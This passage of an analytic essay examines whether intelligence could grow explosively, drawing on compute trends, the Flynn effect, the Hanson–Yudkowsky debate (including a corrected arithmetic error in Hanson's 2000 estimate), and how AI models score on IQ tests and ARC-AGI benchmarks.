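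Better algorithms add to the effect of more computing. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months, and that the computing used to train leading models had grown at least fourfold a year. Together, these trends increase effective computing a little more than tenfold a year. Given the exponents in the table, reducible error would fall by 11% to 29% a year.

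Fourfold annual growth means two doublings a year. Chips that double in performance per dollar every two and a half years supply only 0.4 of a doubling a year, a fifth of that growth. The rest, a factor of about three a year, has to come mostly from larger budgets. In the five fields Thompson and colleagues studied, users also paid for more computing, so their use of it grew faster than hardware improved. They warned that once hardware progress slows, the cost of steady improvement will rise exponentially. If a developer had to triple its budget every year, one billion dollars would become a trillion in a little over six years.

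## Rising human IQ scores

Population, published papers and computing power are possible inputs to intelligence, while IQ scores come closer to measuring intelligence itself. These scores rose for most of the twentieth century in nearly every country with usable records, and Heylighen listed the rise among the trends behind his forecast. If a higher score means a more capable person, the argument from growth no longer needs its second step, the inference from more inputs to more intelligence.

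### How Flynn found the rise

Test publishers regularly reset the average IQ score, which hides any rise over time. In a 1984 paper, James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, measured the rise in American scores using studies in which the same people took two tests, one with older norms than the other. If a group averages 100 against this year's norms and 106 against norms from 20 years ago, the earlier norm group must have performed 6 points worse than today's, a rise of 3 points a decade. By linking many such pairs of tests, Flynn estimated that Americans gained nearly 14 points between 1932 and 1978.

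The other method is to give successive generations the same test. Flynn reports in *Solving the IQ Puzzle* that the Dutch army gave young men the same test of abstract patterns for decades, and that their scores rose by about 20 points between 1952 and 1982.

Either method can mislead, because a new edition may contain easier or harder questions, and researchers may have recruited the two generations of test-takers differently. *To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) used both methods on 1,187 twins from Louisville, Kentucky, tested between 1957 and 1999 with three editions of the same children's test. Children born a decade later scored about 3 points higher on the same edition. The two changes of edition together lowered scores by about 11 points, or 2.6 points a decade over the 42 years between the first and third editions. Two methods with different weaknesses therefore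 gave similar estimates, though only for one city and a sample that was 89% white.

Larger collections of studies give similar estimates. Trahan and colleagues (2014) combined 285 studies in which people took two tests with different norms and found a gain of 2.3 points a decade, or 2.9 on modern editions of the two best-known test families. Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, gathered results for almost 4 million people in 31 countries and found a gain of 2.8 points a decade from 1909 to 2013, which adds up to nearly 30 points, or two standard deviations.

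IQ scores have risen faster on fluid tests, which require reasoning about unfamiliar material, than on crystallised tests, which require knowledge such as vocabulary. Pietschnig and Voracek put the average gain at 4.1 points a decade on fluid tests and 2.1 on crystallised ones. The best-known fluid test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people choose the piece that completes a pattern. Flynn found that someone in the top 10% on Raven's a century ago would be in the bottom 5% today, a shift of about 44 points if scores follow a bell curve.

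If schools had simply taught people more facts, we would expect the reverse. The Louisville results complicate the pattern, however. When Giangrande and colleagues compared editions, the subtests closest to fluid reasoning showed larger gains at most ages. When they compared birth dates, the verbal subtests showed slightly larger gains, but the difference was within the margin of error.

### Whether the gains were speeding up

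In the 1990s, Heylighen wrote that the rise in IQ scores seemed to be accelerating, but warned that the data were limited. His example was the Netherlands, where scores rose by more than 8 points between 1972 and 1982. Since the total gain over thirty years was about 20 points, the two earlier decades must have averaged about 6 points each.

Three decades of results from one country cannot establish a worldwide acceleration. Pietschnig and Voracek looked for points at which the pace changed and found several:

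| Fluid tests | Points a decade | Crystallised tests | Points a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1924–1935 | 9.3 | 1912–1937 | 2.6 |
| 1935–1938 | 5.8 | 1937–1948 | 0.4 |
| 1938–1952 | 2.0 | 1948–1962 | 3.6 |
| 1952–1985 | 4.3 | 1962–1987 | 3.0 |
| 1985–2013 | 2.2 | 1987–2011 | 0.4 |

Gains were largest between the world wars, fell sharply around the Second World War, recovered and then slowed again. The early figures come from fewer studies, so the exact peak is uncertain. The pace of gains in fluid scores doubled between 1938 and 1985, and someone with data from only those years might reasonably have called it acceleration. The pace then halved, three years after Heylighen's Dutch figures end.

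Heylighen did not repeat the claim in a later guest essay, published on the science-fiction author David Brin's blog in *The Flynn Effect* (2013). There he gives a steady rate of about three points a decade, which is linear growth. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (2024) likewise describes the American gain as constant for about a century.

### The missing renaissance

The Dutch result troubled Flynn because it implied a huge increase in the number of very able people. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100, about 0.4% of people score above 140. If everyone gains 20 points, the average rises to 120 and about 9% score above 140. The Netherlands should therefore have had 24 times as many people above 140 as a generation earlier, and more than 50 times as many above 150.

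Flynn (1987) argued that this would have caused "a cultural renaissance too great to be overlooked". He searched Dutch newspapers and magazines for mentions of a surge in genius and found none, and the Netherlands was granting fewer patents than in the 1960s. He concluded that the tests measured some kind of abstract problem-solving ability with only a weak link to intelligence. He later replaced that view with a subtler one, according to A Medley of Potpourri's *Flynn effect* (2019).

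The figure of 24 assumes that everyone gained equally. In Spain, researchers compared two large samples of children tested 30 years apart and found an average gain of 9.7 points, concentrated in the lower half and negligible in the upper half, according to the encyclopedia article *Flynn effect*. Gains of that kind narrow the spread of scores, which makes a large difference at the top:

| New average, old scale | Standard deviation | Share above 140 | Increase |
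|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 0.4% | none |
| 110 | 15 | 2.3% | 6-fold |
| 110 | 12 | 0.6% | 1.6-fold |
| 120 | 15 | 9.1% | 24-fold |
| 120 | 12 | 4.8% | 12-fold |

If the average rises by 10 points and the spread of scores narrows modestly, the number of very high scorers rises by only 60%, which a country could easily fail to notice. So part of Flynn's puzzle may come from applying the bell curve too mechanically. The puzzle remains for the Netherlands, where the average gain was so large that even with a narrower spread, the number of very high scorers increases 12-fold.

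Heylighen, by contrast, thought the renaissance had happened, in the form of ever faster scientific discovery and technological innovation. He argued in the guest post that if hundreds or thousands of scientists now work at Einstein's level, none of them would stand out, and their subjects would be too specialised for the public to appreciate. He has a point about fame, which depends on rank as well as ability.

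But nobody would stand out if there were no new Einsteins either. A better test is how much individual researchers publish, which Fanelli and Larivière found had not risen in a century. A defender can reply that problems became harder at the same time, as the work of Bloom and colleagues suggests, so scientists needed more ability just to keep up. Heylighen suggested something similar about daily life. If harder problems did offset the gains in ability, those gains did not make progress explosive.

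Heylighen used the growth of science to argue that the IQ gains were real, so treating those gains as independent support for a forecast based on the growth of science would count the same evidence twice.

### What a higher score measures

Psychologists use a statistical factor called *g*, for general cognitive ability, to summarise the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental task to do well on others. A simple version of the model for a person's score on subtest $j$ is

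$$Y_j = \tau_j + \lambda_j F + e_j$$

where $F$ is the person's general ability, $\lambda_j$ is the subtest's loading (how strongly it depends on that ability), $\tau_j$ is the score to expect from someone of average ability, and $e_j$ is everything else, including luck.

The test has measurement invariance across two generations if $\tau_j$ and $\lambda_j$ are the same for both. In plain terms, two people of equal ability should get the same score on average, whenever they were born. If that holds and average ability rises by $\Delta F$, each subtest should rise in proportion to its loading:

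$$\Delta Y_j = \lambda_j\,\Delta F$$

American children's scores do not follow this rule. By Flynn's count, they gained about 24 points between 1947 and 2002 on the Similarities subtest, which asks what two things have in common, but about 4 on vocabulary and about 2 on arithmetic. Similarities and vocabulary are both good indicators of *g*, with similar loadings, so a rise in general ability alone could not have produced such different gains on the two.

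Wicherts and colleagues (2004) tested invariance on five datasets from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia, allowing for more than one underlying ability. Invariance failed in all five. A person from the later generation could be expected to do better on some subtests than an equally able person from the earlier one, so the gains could not be due only to a rise in the abilities the tests were supposed to measure. The result is still compatible with some rise in those abilities, because invariance fails even if scores on only a few subtests change for other reasons.

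Giangrande and colleagues reached a milder version of this conclusion with newer methods. They first assumed that all the gains came through *g*, then checked the subtests one at a time for departures from that pattern. They found departures in eight of the eleven. Vocabulary scores rose about 3 points a decade less than expected from the gain in *g*, while scores on Coding, a timed symbol-matching task, rose about 3 points more. Their model fitted the data poorly by some standard criteria, probably because a single factor is too simple for this test.

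Pietschnig and Voracek also concluded that the gains were not in *g*, because they were larger on the tests they classed as depending less on it. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they assumed that crystallised tests depend most on *g* and fluid tests least. Many psychologists have long regarded Raven's matrices, a fluid test, as one of the best measures of *g*. If the classification were reversed, the same results would suggest that the gains were in *g*.

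### Flynn's abstract habits and the decathlon

Flynn later attributed the gains to new habits of thought. Schooling and modern work had taught people to classify things and to reason about hypothetical cases, which he called putting on "scientific spectacles". Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, a person in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. That is a sensible answer for somebody who cares about what animals are for, but the answer that earns full marks is that both are mammals. The new habits explain why scores rose so much on Similarities and abstract patterns, and so little on arithmetic and general knowledge.

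Flynn calculated that the average American of 1900 would have scored 67 against the norms of 2000, low enough to suggest an intellectual disability. But the people of 1900 ran farms and railways and could follow the rules of baseball. They lacked practice at a kind of reasoning that the tests measure but their lives seldom required.

Flynn's *Beyond the Flynn Effect* presents the remaining difficulty as a paradox. People who do well on one subtest tend to do well on the others, yet scores on the subtests improve independently over time, so intelligence seems to be both one thing and many. Flynn resolved this by comparing intelligence to athletics. In a decathlon, people who sprint fast also tend to do well at the hurdles and the long jump, and a statistician could extract a general athletic factor from the results. If sprinting became fashionable and a whole generation trained for it, sprint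 times would improve greatly and hurdling somewhat, while the 1,500 metres and the shot put would stay the same. The better athletes in each generation would still tend to be better at most events, so the general factor would survive even though the average athlete had not improved in every event.

Boston Review notes that IQ scores are the strongest predictors of how well people do in life. That evidence comes from comparing people of the same generation. A generation with higher scores than the last will not necessarily do better by the same amount, just as a generation that sprints faster will not necessarily be better at the shot put.

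Giangrande and colleagues object to calling such gains "hollow", the sceptics' term for a rise that does not reflect *g*. They point out that iodine deficiency and brain injury do not lower all subtest scores in proportion to *g* either, yet nobody regards those losses as unimportant. They add that *g* is a statistical summary and that other theories explain the correlations without it, including one in which separate abilities strengthen one another as a child grows. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the gains are worthless, but the argument from growth requires a rise in general capability, not only in abilities that modern life rewards.

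### Evidence that part of the gain is real

Better health is the clearest case of a change that raised IQ scores. Iodine deficiency in pregnancy and infancy damages the developing brain. Feyrer, Politi and Weil (2017) studied the introduction of iodised salt in the United States in the 1920s, inferring army recruits' test scores from their placements. They estimated that it raised IQ by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population. Lead is another example. American children's blood lead levels fell during some of the decades in which their scores rose, though this overlap in timing is weaker evidence than a comparison between regions with different amounts of iodine.

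Schooling raises scores too. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined studies of more than 600,000 people, including studies of reforms that forced pupils to stay at school longer, and found that each additional year of education added between one and five points. Education cannot explain the whole rise, since scores also rose among children too young for school and at times when the length of schooling did not change. Pietschnig and Voracek considered education an important contributor but concluded that it could not account for the large gains in fluid intelligence.

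Some of the largest gains have occurred in poor regions. *IQ on the Rise* (Daley et al., 2003) compared children in Embu, a rural district of Kenya, in 1984 with children there in 1998, and found the largest gain on Raven's matrices. Pietschnig and Voracek estimate this gain at about 1.8 points a year, or 25 points in 14 years. Few of these families had the computers and television that some writers credit for the rise in rich countries. Better food, more schooling and more literate parents are more likely causes.

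Other explanations are weaker. Heylighen suggested that smaller families give each child more attention, but Pietschnig and Voracek found that gains since 1960 were, if anything, larger where birth rates were higher. They treated this finding cautiously because national birth rates are only a rough guide to family size. More marriage between people from different communities could explain at most about 3 points in 50 years. Willingness to guess on multiple-choice questions did contribute, and that part of the gain reflects how people take tests.

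The effects of rising IQ scores outside testing are harder to show. Pietschnig and Voracek mention that researchers have pointed to younger top chess players, better results from younger bridge players, and rising numbers of patents and scientific papers, but all of these could have other causes. Chess players now train against computers, and the number of papers depends on how many scientists are employed by governments and firms. Encyclopedia.pub reports similar generational gains in memory for facts and events, which at least suggests that the improvement was not confined to puzzles.

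The evidence supports a real improvement of uncertain size. Children who avoided malnutrition and stayed at school longer grew up more able. But the gain of 20 or 30 IQ points overstates the improvement in general capability, because much of the gain was on particular subtests.

### Levelling off and reversal

Several of the likely causes have natural limits. Once every child gets enough iodine, more iodine won't raise scores further, and a country can benefit from removing lead from petrol only once. In his comments on Heylighen's essay, Brin hoped that researchers would find dozens more obstacles like iodine deficiency and lead, because removing them is the easiest way to make people more able. Heylighen expected further gains from education and mental stimulation, and saw no apparent limit to what the Internet could provide.

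By then the gains had already slowed in Pietschnig and Voracek's data. The rise in full-scale scores, which combine several kinds of subtest, slowed from 3.0 points a decade to 2.3 in the mid-1970s. Flynn was more optimistic, telling Scientific American in *Can We Keep Getting Smarter?* that, to his amazement, the increases were continuing in the twenty-first century. The two findings are compatible, because scores can rise in some countries and stall in others. Encyclopedia.pub lists reports of falling scores since the 1990s in Norway, Denmark, Sweden, Finland, Britain, the Netherlands, Australia and the German-speaking countries. It attributes some of the apparent falls to outdated parts of the tests.

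Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) studied scores from Norway, where nearly all young men took the same kind of test before military service. Scores rose among men born from 1962 to about 1975, then fell among those born up to 1991. Differences between brothers showed the same rise, turning point and fall, after allowing for the small disadvantage of being born later in a family. This counts against two popular explanations for such a fall, immigration and less able parents having more children. Both change which families the test-takers come from, so neither would make a younger brother score lower than an older one.

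The cause must therefore be something that changed within families over time, such as schooling, leisure or the way young men approached the test. Bratsberg and Rogeberg could not tell which. Their result rules out genetic decline as the main explanation and means that the environment can lower scores as readily as it once raised them.

Dworak and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of nearly 400,000 adults in the United States who took an online test between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell in verbal reasoning, pattern matrices, and letter and number series, but rose between 2011 and 2018 in a task that involves mentally rotating objects. The participants were volunteers who found the website themselves, so changes in who visited it, or in how hard they tried, could explain part of the decline. The opposite trends across subtests fit Flynn's decathlon analogy and are hard to reconcile with a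 general rise or fall in intelligence.

Giangrande and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that researchers still debate whether the rise in IQ scores has continued, slowed or reversed, and their data end in 1999. In rich countries, a continued rise at the old rate is now the least likely of the three, while poorer countries probably still have large gains to make.

### How fast human scores could rise

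Even if the whole rise had been in general capability, it would have been slow compared with a fast transition. At 3 points a decade, the average score would take 150 years to reach 145, a level now reached by roughly one person in 740. At the Dutch rate, it would take almost 70 years. At rural Kenya's rate, it would take 25 years, but that rate came from relieving poverty, and nobody has seen it in a country that was already healthy and well schooled.

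The rise is also in average scores. Many more people came to solve problems that a few could already solve in 1900. IQ tests have a maximum score, so they cannot be used to tell whether the best minds had moved beyond the earlier human range. For science, the ability of the best researchers may matter more than the average, and there is almost no evidence on whether that ability has risen.

Feedback is the most promising way to turn these gains into an argument for a jump. Dickens and Flynn (2001) proposed that a small improvement in people's surroundings grows through "social multipliers". People who become slightly better at reasoning make more demanding colleagues, parents and friends, which raises everyone else's ability a little further. Suppose each point gained leads to $m$ further points by this route. The total gain from one initial point is then

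$$1 + m + m^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-m}$$

as long as $m$ is less than 1. With $m = 0.5$ the gain doubles, and with $m = 0.9$ it grows tenfold, but in both cases it stops. Only if $m$ reached 1 would the rise continue without further help. Scores slowed in the late twentieth century and then fell in some countries, which suggests that human feedback of this kind is below that threshold. Nobody has measured the multiplier directly, so it may also be that $m$ was high for a time and then dropped.

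Machine intelligence need not rise as slowly as human IQ scores have, because AI developers do not have to wait for a new generation to grow up. The IQ gains therefore set no upper limit on how fast AI can improve, though Hanson has used them as a benchmark for machine progress. They are more useful as evidence about the difficulty of measuring intelligence, since scores on well-designed tests rose smoothly for decades across dozens of countries, and psychologists still disagree about how much of that rise was intelligence.

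## Hanson's estimate of machine progress from IQ gains

In 1998, Robin Hanson cited the rise in IQ scores as a reason to doubt that intelligence would explode once it could improve itself. In 2000, he used the same rise to estimate how fast intelligence would grow once computers did most of the world's thinking. That estimate contains an arithmetic error, and correcting it makes the predicted doubling times about seven times longer.

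### The 1998 exchange

The first argument comes from the discussion Hanson organised about Vinge's ideas. After the invited comments, the debate continued for two weeks on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists.

Hanson (1998) thought people solve the easier problems first, which leaves the harder ones. People who expected an intelligence explosion often imagined an engineer that redesigns its own mind to be 1% smarter, then uses the extra ability to find the next 1% sooner. Hanson objected that this assumes the task stays equally hard. He noted that IQ scores had risen without accelerating, and that software had made computer engineers more capable without speeding up Moore's law.

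Billy Brown, another member of the list, replied that making an AI 1% smarter doesn't show how hard the next 1% will be. It might be 10% harder, 0.5% harder or no harder. Suppose the first step takes a week and each step makes the AI work 1% faster. If the steps never get harder, infinitely many of them take 101 weeks in total. If each is 0.5% harder than the last, they take 202 weeks. If each is 10% harder, the fifty-first step alone takes 71 weeks. There is an explosion only if difficulty rises by less than 1% per step, and neither man had a measurement of that increase.

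Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's cases contain no feedback. "The Flynn effect improves brains, not evolution," he wrote, in a reply that Hanson quoted in December 1998. Higher IQ scores had not improved the process that makes brains, and faster chips had not improved the brains of chip designers. An AI that rewrites itself would have this feedback, because each gain in intelligence would let it see improvements it could not have thought of before.

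Hanson called this a theory of a "magic something else". IQ, knowledge, communication and design aids had all improved, but Yudkowsky counted none of these improvements as feedback, because by "intelligence" he meant something the usual measures don't capture. Hanson accepted that such a thing might exist.

The charge is only partly fair. Yudkowsky had identified the missing ability as that of a mind to redesign itself, which no school or software package had given people. But he offered no evidence of how much a mind would gain from it.

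Yudkowsky (1998) replied a few hours later that a Neanderthal could have made Hanson's argument by pointing to larger skulls and sharper stones, and "still the Cro-Magnons came". He preferred to learn from evolutionary ages rather than economies. He put the age before modern human intelligence at three million years, the present one at fifty thousand so far, and the next at a few weeks at most. But the second age is 60 times shorter than the first, and shortening it by the same factor again gives about 830 years, not a few weeks. He also wrote in the post that he did not think he had any more predictive ability than a Neanderthal.

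### Feedback through tools

Chip design is a better example for Hanson than IQ scores because it contains some feedback. In *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Damien Sullivan pointed out that engineers use each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next. He doubted they could design current chips without the earlier ones, at least within two years. But he saw no reason why this feedback should make growth explosive rather than exponential.

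Hanson made a related point about Yudkowsky's version of the scenario that Chalmers later used, in which computers take over chip research. He argued that if the doubling time depended on the amount of thinking devoted to chips, it should already have shortened as the field hired more people. He believed it had not, and asked whether anyone had figures. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the scenario to illustrate positive feedback, not as a technical argument for it. Two decades later, Bloom and colleagues found that research effort had increased 18-fold with no change in the pace of doubling.

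He took a more careful position in *AI big wins* (Yudkowsky, 1998), accepting that any one mind's list of possible improvements probably behaves as Hanson said, with the best ideas used up first. But he expected each jump in intelligence to produce a new list, and he thought the AI would be stuck if it didn't. In a passage that Hanson quoted, he defined the "Transcend Point" as the level at which gains in intelligence start to make the AI efficient enough to sustain further gains. This corresponds to $m$ reaching 1 in Dickens and Flynn's social multiplier.

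Hanson asked what the forecast of very fast growth was based on, if not comparison with other cases of growth. Yudkowsky answered, in effect, that he had designed the system and was explaining how he thought it would work. Nobody had built the system, so he could only say what he expected it to do.

The two men resumed the argument in 2008, in blog posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson's new example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought good tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large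 community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky attributed the failure to low "recursivity", the speed at which a team's output becomes an input to its further work. Hanson was not sure he understood the term. The example shows that a feedback loop can exist but be far too weak to produce runaway growth. It is less informative about a loop that includes the designer's own mind, which Engelbart's tools did not change.

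### The calculation of October 2000

Hanson made his estimate in response to Dan Fabulich (2000), who asked in *Intelligence increase* how much computation it takes to raise intelligence. If each equal step in intelligence needs exponentially more computation, progress could slow down even for a mind that keeps improving. If exponential gains need only steadily more computation, intelligence will "go through the roof". Fabulich thought nobody knew which was true.

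On 3 October 2000 Hanson replied that the Flynn effect provided data. He assumed that IQ per person is a power of humanity's total computation so far, $X$:

$$\text{IQ} \propto X^{\beta} \qquad\qquad \beta = \frac{g_{IQ}}{g_X}$$

Here $g_{IQ}$ and $g_X$ are yearly growth rates. Hanson used population, growing at about 1.5% a year, and world product (the value of everything the world produces), growing at about 4%, as stand-ins for the growth of $X$. If computers came to dominate the total and their computation doubled every two years, IQ would double every $2/\beta$ years.

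Hanson put IQ growth at about 3% a year and got exponents of about 1.4 for population and 0.5 for world product. IQ would then double every 1.4 or 4 years. He called this a dramatic speedup, but far less than super-minds appearing overnight.

Hanson's figure of 3% a year is wrong. IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade, or 0.3% a year relative to a score of 100, so Hanson probably mistook a rate per decade for a rate per year. Hal Finney had posted Flynn's estimate for the United States to an Extropians list in 1995. At 3% a year, a population that averaged 100 in 1950 would have averaged almost 440 on the same norms by 2000. Hanson's exponents also fit growth of about 2% rather than 3%.

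| Growth of IQ a year | Exponent, from population | IQ doubles every | Exponent, from world product | IQ doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, as Hanson stated | 2 | 1 year | 0.75 | 2.7 years |
| About 2%, as his exponents imply | 1.4 | 1.4 years | 0.5 | 4 years |
| 0.3%, from 3 points a decade | 0.2 | 10 years | 0.075 | 27 years |

The slip affects the doubling times but not the relative speedup. Population growing at 1.5% a year doubles in about 46 years, and world product growing at 4% a year doubles in just under 18. If computing doubles every two years instead, IQ grows about 23 times as fast as before using the population figure, or about 9 times as fast using world product, whatever its old rate was.

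### The estimate in IQ points

Hanson noticed that the graph of IQ scores looked linear. If so, he wrote, future growth should also be linear and more limited, though faster by a similar factor. He did not work out the figures, but they can be calculated from the same inputs. At 0.3 points a year, IQ rises by about 14 points while population doubles and by about 5 while world product doubles. If each doubling of computing brought the same gain, and computing doubled every two years, the rise would be about 7 or 2.6 points a year.

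This version of the estimate is better because it matches the shape of the data. At those rates the average would rise from 100 to 145 in about 6 or 17 years, compared with 150 at the old rate. There is no explosion, because the yearly gain stays constant. But a machine that gained 7 points a year would go from average to very rare human ability within a decade, which is fast enough to matter a great deal.

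### Problems with the assumptions

IQ has no true zero, so the percentage version depends on the scale. If IQ were scaled to an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same gain would be 0.4% a year, and the corrected doubling times would fall from 10 and 27 years to 7.5 and 20. The version in points avoids this problem, though it still assumes that a point means the same at every level.

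The definition of $X$ matters even more. Hanson wrote of computation "so far", which is a running total. A running total grows as fast as the yearly amount only if that amount has always grown at the same rate, and population has not. On von Foerster and colleagues' curve, people lived about 650 billion person-years between year 1 and 1960 and added 2.8 billion in 1960, an increase of about 0.4%. Using 0.4% instead of 1.5% gives an exponent of about 0.7, so IQ doubles every three years, or rises by about 25 points a year in the linear version. Treating $X$ as a running total therefore cancels most of the correction.

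Two quantities can also rise together without one causing the other. Any quantity that grew steadily through the twentieth century would yield an exponent. Computing per dollar is an example, since by Kurzweil's figures it was already doubling about every two years in the 1950s and 1960s. At that pace, IQ rose by about 0.6 points per doubling, so if computing keeps doubling every two years, IQ should keep rising by 0.3 points a year, with no speedup. Hanson gets a speedup only because he assumes that machine computation will do what extra people or output did. His model also fits the later data badly. Norwegian scores fell among men born after about 1975, while world population and output kept growing.

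On the list, Peter McCluskey argued that IQ tests mainly measure what people can do in isolation, so he found it hard to believe that the rest of humanity's computation affected the scores. He suspected that scores had risen because women had begun to give more weight to intelligence when choosing partners. Hanson accepted the usual view that selection had not had enough time to produce the gains, though he granted that this view could be wrong, and inferred that the tests must reflect important social effects. The later comparison of Norwegian brothers supports him against a genetic explanation, at least for the changes in Norway. But social causes also include things other than the amount of computation, such as iodised salt and longer schooling.

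Hanson also used the IQ gains to argue that human intelligence already improves through feedback. Since chimps were not raising human IQ, Hanson reasoned, humans must be, through an "autocatalytic positive feedback loop". That does not follow, because feedback requires a gain in intelligence to help cause the next gain. When people added iodine to salt, for example, it raised scores whether or not the higher scores led anyone to add more.

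Education is a more plausible loop. Hanson argued in *What is Intelligence?* (1996) that research improves education, which improves research. Eugene Leitl agreed, but said the individual minds in the loop had stayed virtually constant. He added in 2000 that such growth would level off unless minds moved to a new physical basis, since no amount of study would let him factor enormous numbers in his head. Hanson replied that in many fields, including particle accelerators and train engines, each technology had levelled off, but the long-run trend across successive technologies had stayed exponential.

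### Machines as additional people

The speedup therefore depends on whether machines contribute to intelligence the way additional people would. Hanson thought AIs would resemble people in how they learn and how fast. He accepted that they might redesign their hardware and low-level code, but expected few large gains once they had made the easy ones.

In some ways, machines would be more useful than Hanson's model assumes. For example, copying a program also copies what it has learned, as Kurzweil noted. In other ways, they would be less useful. A calculation in a badly designed program may add nothing to anyone's intelligence, and much of the world's computing goes to tasks such as playing video. Hanson referred to "effective" compute cycles, but neither population nor world product shows how many machine calculations equal a year of human thought.

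The absence of any acceleration by 1998 does not rule out a rapid jump later. In the September debate, Finney suggested that computers might still have been too small a part of the total to affect the rate of progress. If they supplied 1% of it and doubled every two years while the human part stayed the same, they would pass half of the total in about 13 years. The total would grow slowly for most of that time, so there would be little sign in IQ or economic growth of the coming acceleration.

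Hanson also thought it made little sense to imagine a computer in a small lab suddenly becoming superintelligent, because in his model intelligence depends on the computation of the whole world. This conclusion assumes that progress anywhere helps everyone and that no lab has more than a tiny share of the computing. The IQ data support neither assumption, since they are averages for whole populations.

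Yudkowsky's objection holds against the use of IQ scores. The people whose scores rose could not redesign their own brains, so their gains cannot show what would happen if a mind could. But his forecast of a transition within weeks still lacks support. Hanson's point that problems get harder has held up better, because the chip industry had improving tools and far more researchers, yet Moore's law did not speed up. This is a reason to ask how fast problems get harder before predicting an explosion, though it does not show that they get harder fast enough to prevent one.

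Hanson thought history left open the possibility of very rapid growth. Two months after his IQ estimate, he published a different extrapolation in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000). He divided two million years of world product into three growth modes, hunting, farming and industry, each about a hundred times faster than the one before. Another such change would cut a doubling time of 18 years to about nine weeks. Hanson wrote that the record only "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century. It contains just two earlier changes to extrapolate from.

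## AI test scores and general ability

Hanson estimated machine progress from human IQ scores when no computer could take an ordinary IQ test, but AI systems now can. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) describes a website that estimates IQs for leading models and shows a gain of about 60 points in 30 months. That is 24 points a year, 80 times as fast as human scores rose, at 3 points a decade. If IQ points meant the same for AI as for people, a fast transition would already be under way.

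### IQ tests taken by machines

In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model scored 136 on the public online test of Mensa Norway, a society for people with high IQs, but 116 on an unpublished test, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. About one person in 120 reaches 136, while one in seven reaches 116. Because the Mensa test is public, o3 may have seen its puzzles or close copies in training. The two tests may also differ in difficulty, so familiarity may not explain the whole gap.

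A year later two models were tied at 145 on the Mensa test, and Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) called the rise from 135 "exponential growth". Two scores are not enough to show that growth is exponential. The test also cannot measure any further improvement, because 145 is the highest score it gives.

A deeper problem with using human norms is that a machine's score may not mean what a person's does. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare the practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. Psychologists have studied large samples of people to find which wider abilities go with a high IQ score. Researchers would have to repeat that work for machines, starting with whether the test measures the same abilities in them as in people. This condition, called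 measurement invariance, failed even between generations of people.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave ten models three tests designed for people, including Raven's matrices, in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. People solve about 81% of the matrices when they see them as pictures, but nine volunteers solved only about 44% of a version written in letters and symbols. The models, by contrast, did better with text than with pictures, and the best of them beat the volunteers on the text version.

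In another test, the player must find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes that cannot contain one. People mostly struggled to remember which boxes they had opened. The models had access to the full record of their moves, yet several scored near zero on the harder picture version. In one comparison, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the team added a text description of what the picture already showed.

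Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to score lower on the versions of the tests that people found harder. For the other eight models, the relationship was absent or reversed. The human samples were tiny and most of the models date from 2025, so the details may not hold for current systems. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a model that scores 145 has all the abilities we would expect of the one person in 740 who reaches that level.

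Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop tests specifically for AI instead. They object to interpreting AI systems' scores as if they were human scores, which leaves open whether AI systems have a general ability of their own.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet, who had argued in 2012 that progress is linear, designed a test of general ability in 2019. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so skill gained only through extensive practice does not count. The test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of small puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The examples might show closed outlines on the left and the same outlines filled with yellow on the right. No puzzle needs language or school knowledge, and each has its own rule, so memorised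 answers should not help.

In 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests and has released two harder versions. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people took an average of 30 seconds to solve a puzzle in the original version and 300 seconds in ARC-AGI-2.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple video games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. A player can press a few keys or select a cell, but gets no instructions and is never told the goal. The score depends on how many moves the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ moves and the AI takes $a$, then

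$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap for levels that the AI finishes faster than people. Taking twice as many moves as a person earns 25%, and taking ten times as many would earn 1%. Later levels count for more. A system that solved only the first of five levels in every game, at the human pace, would score 6.7% overall.

| Version | Released | Early score | Later score |
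|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (2020 competition) | 53.5% (2024 competition) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% (May 2025) | Above 90% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (at release) | 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

The competition entries ran under tighter limits than the commercial models. The best 2025 entry on ARC-AGI-2 reached 24% with a small model of four billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved both September scores on ARC-AGI-3, and they were still the record when Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reviewed them in October 2026.

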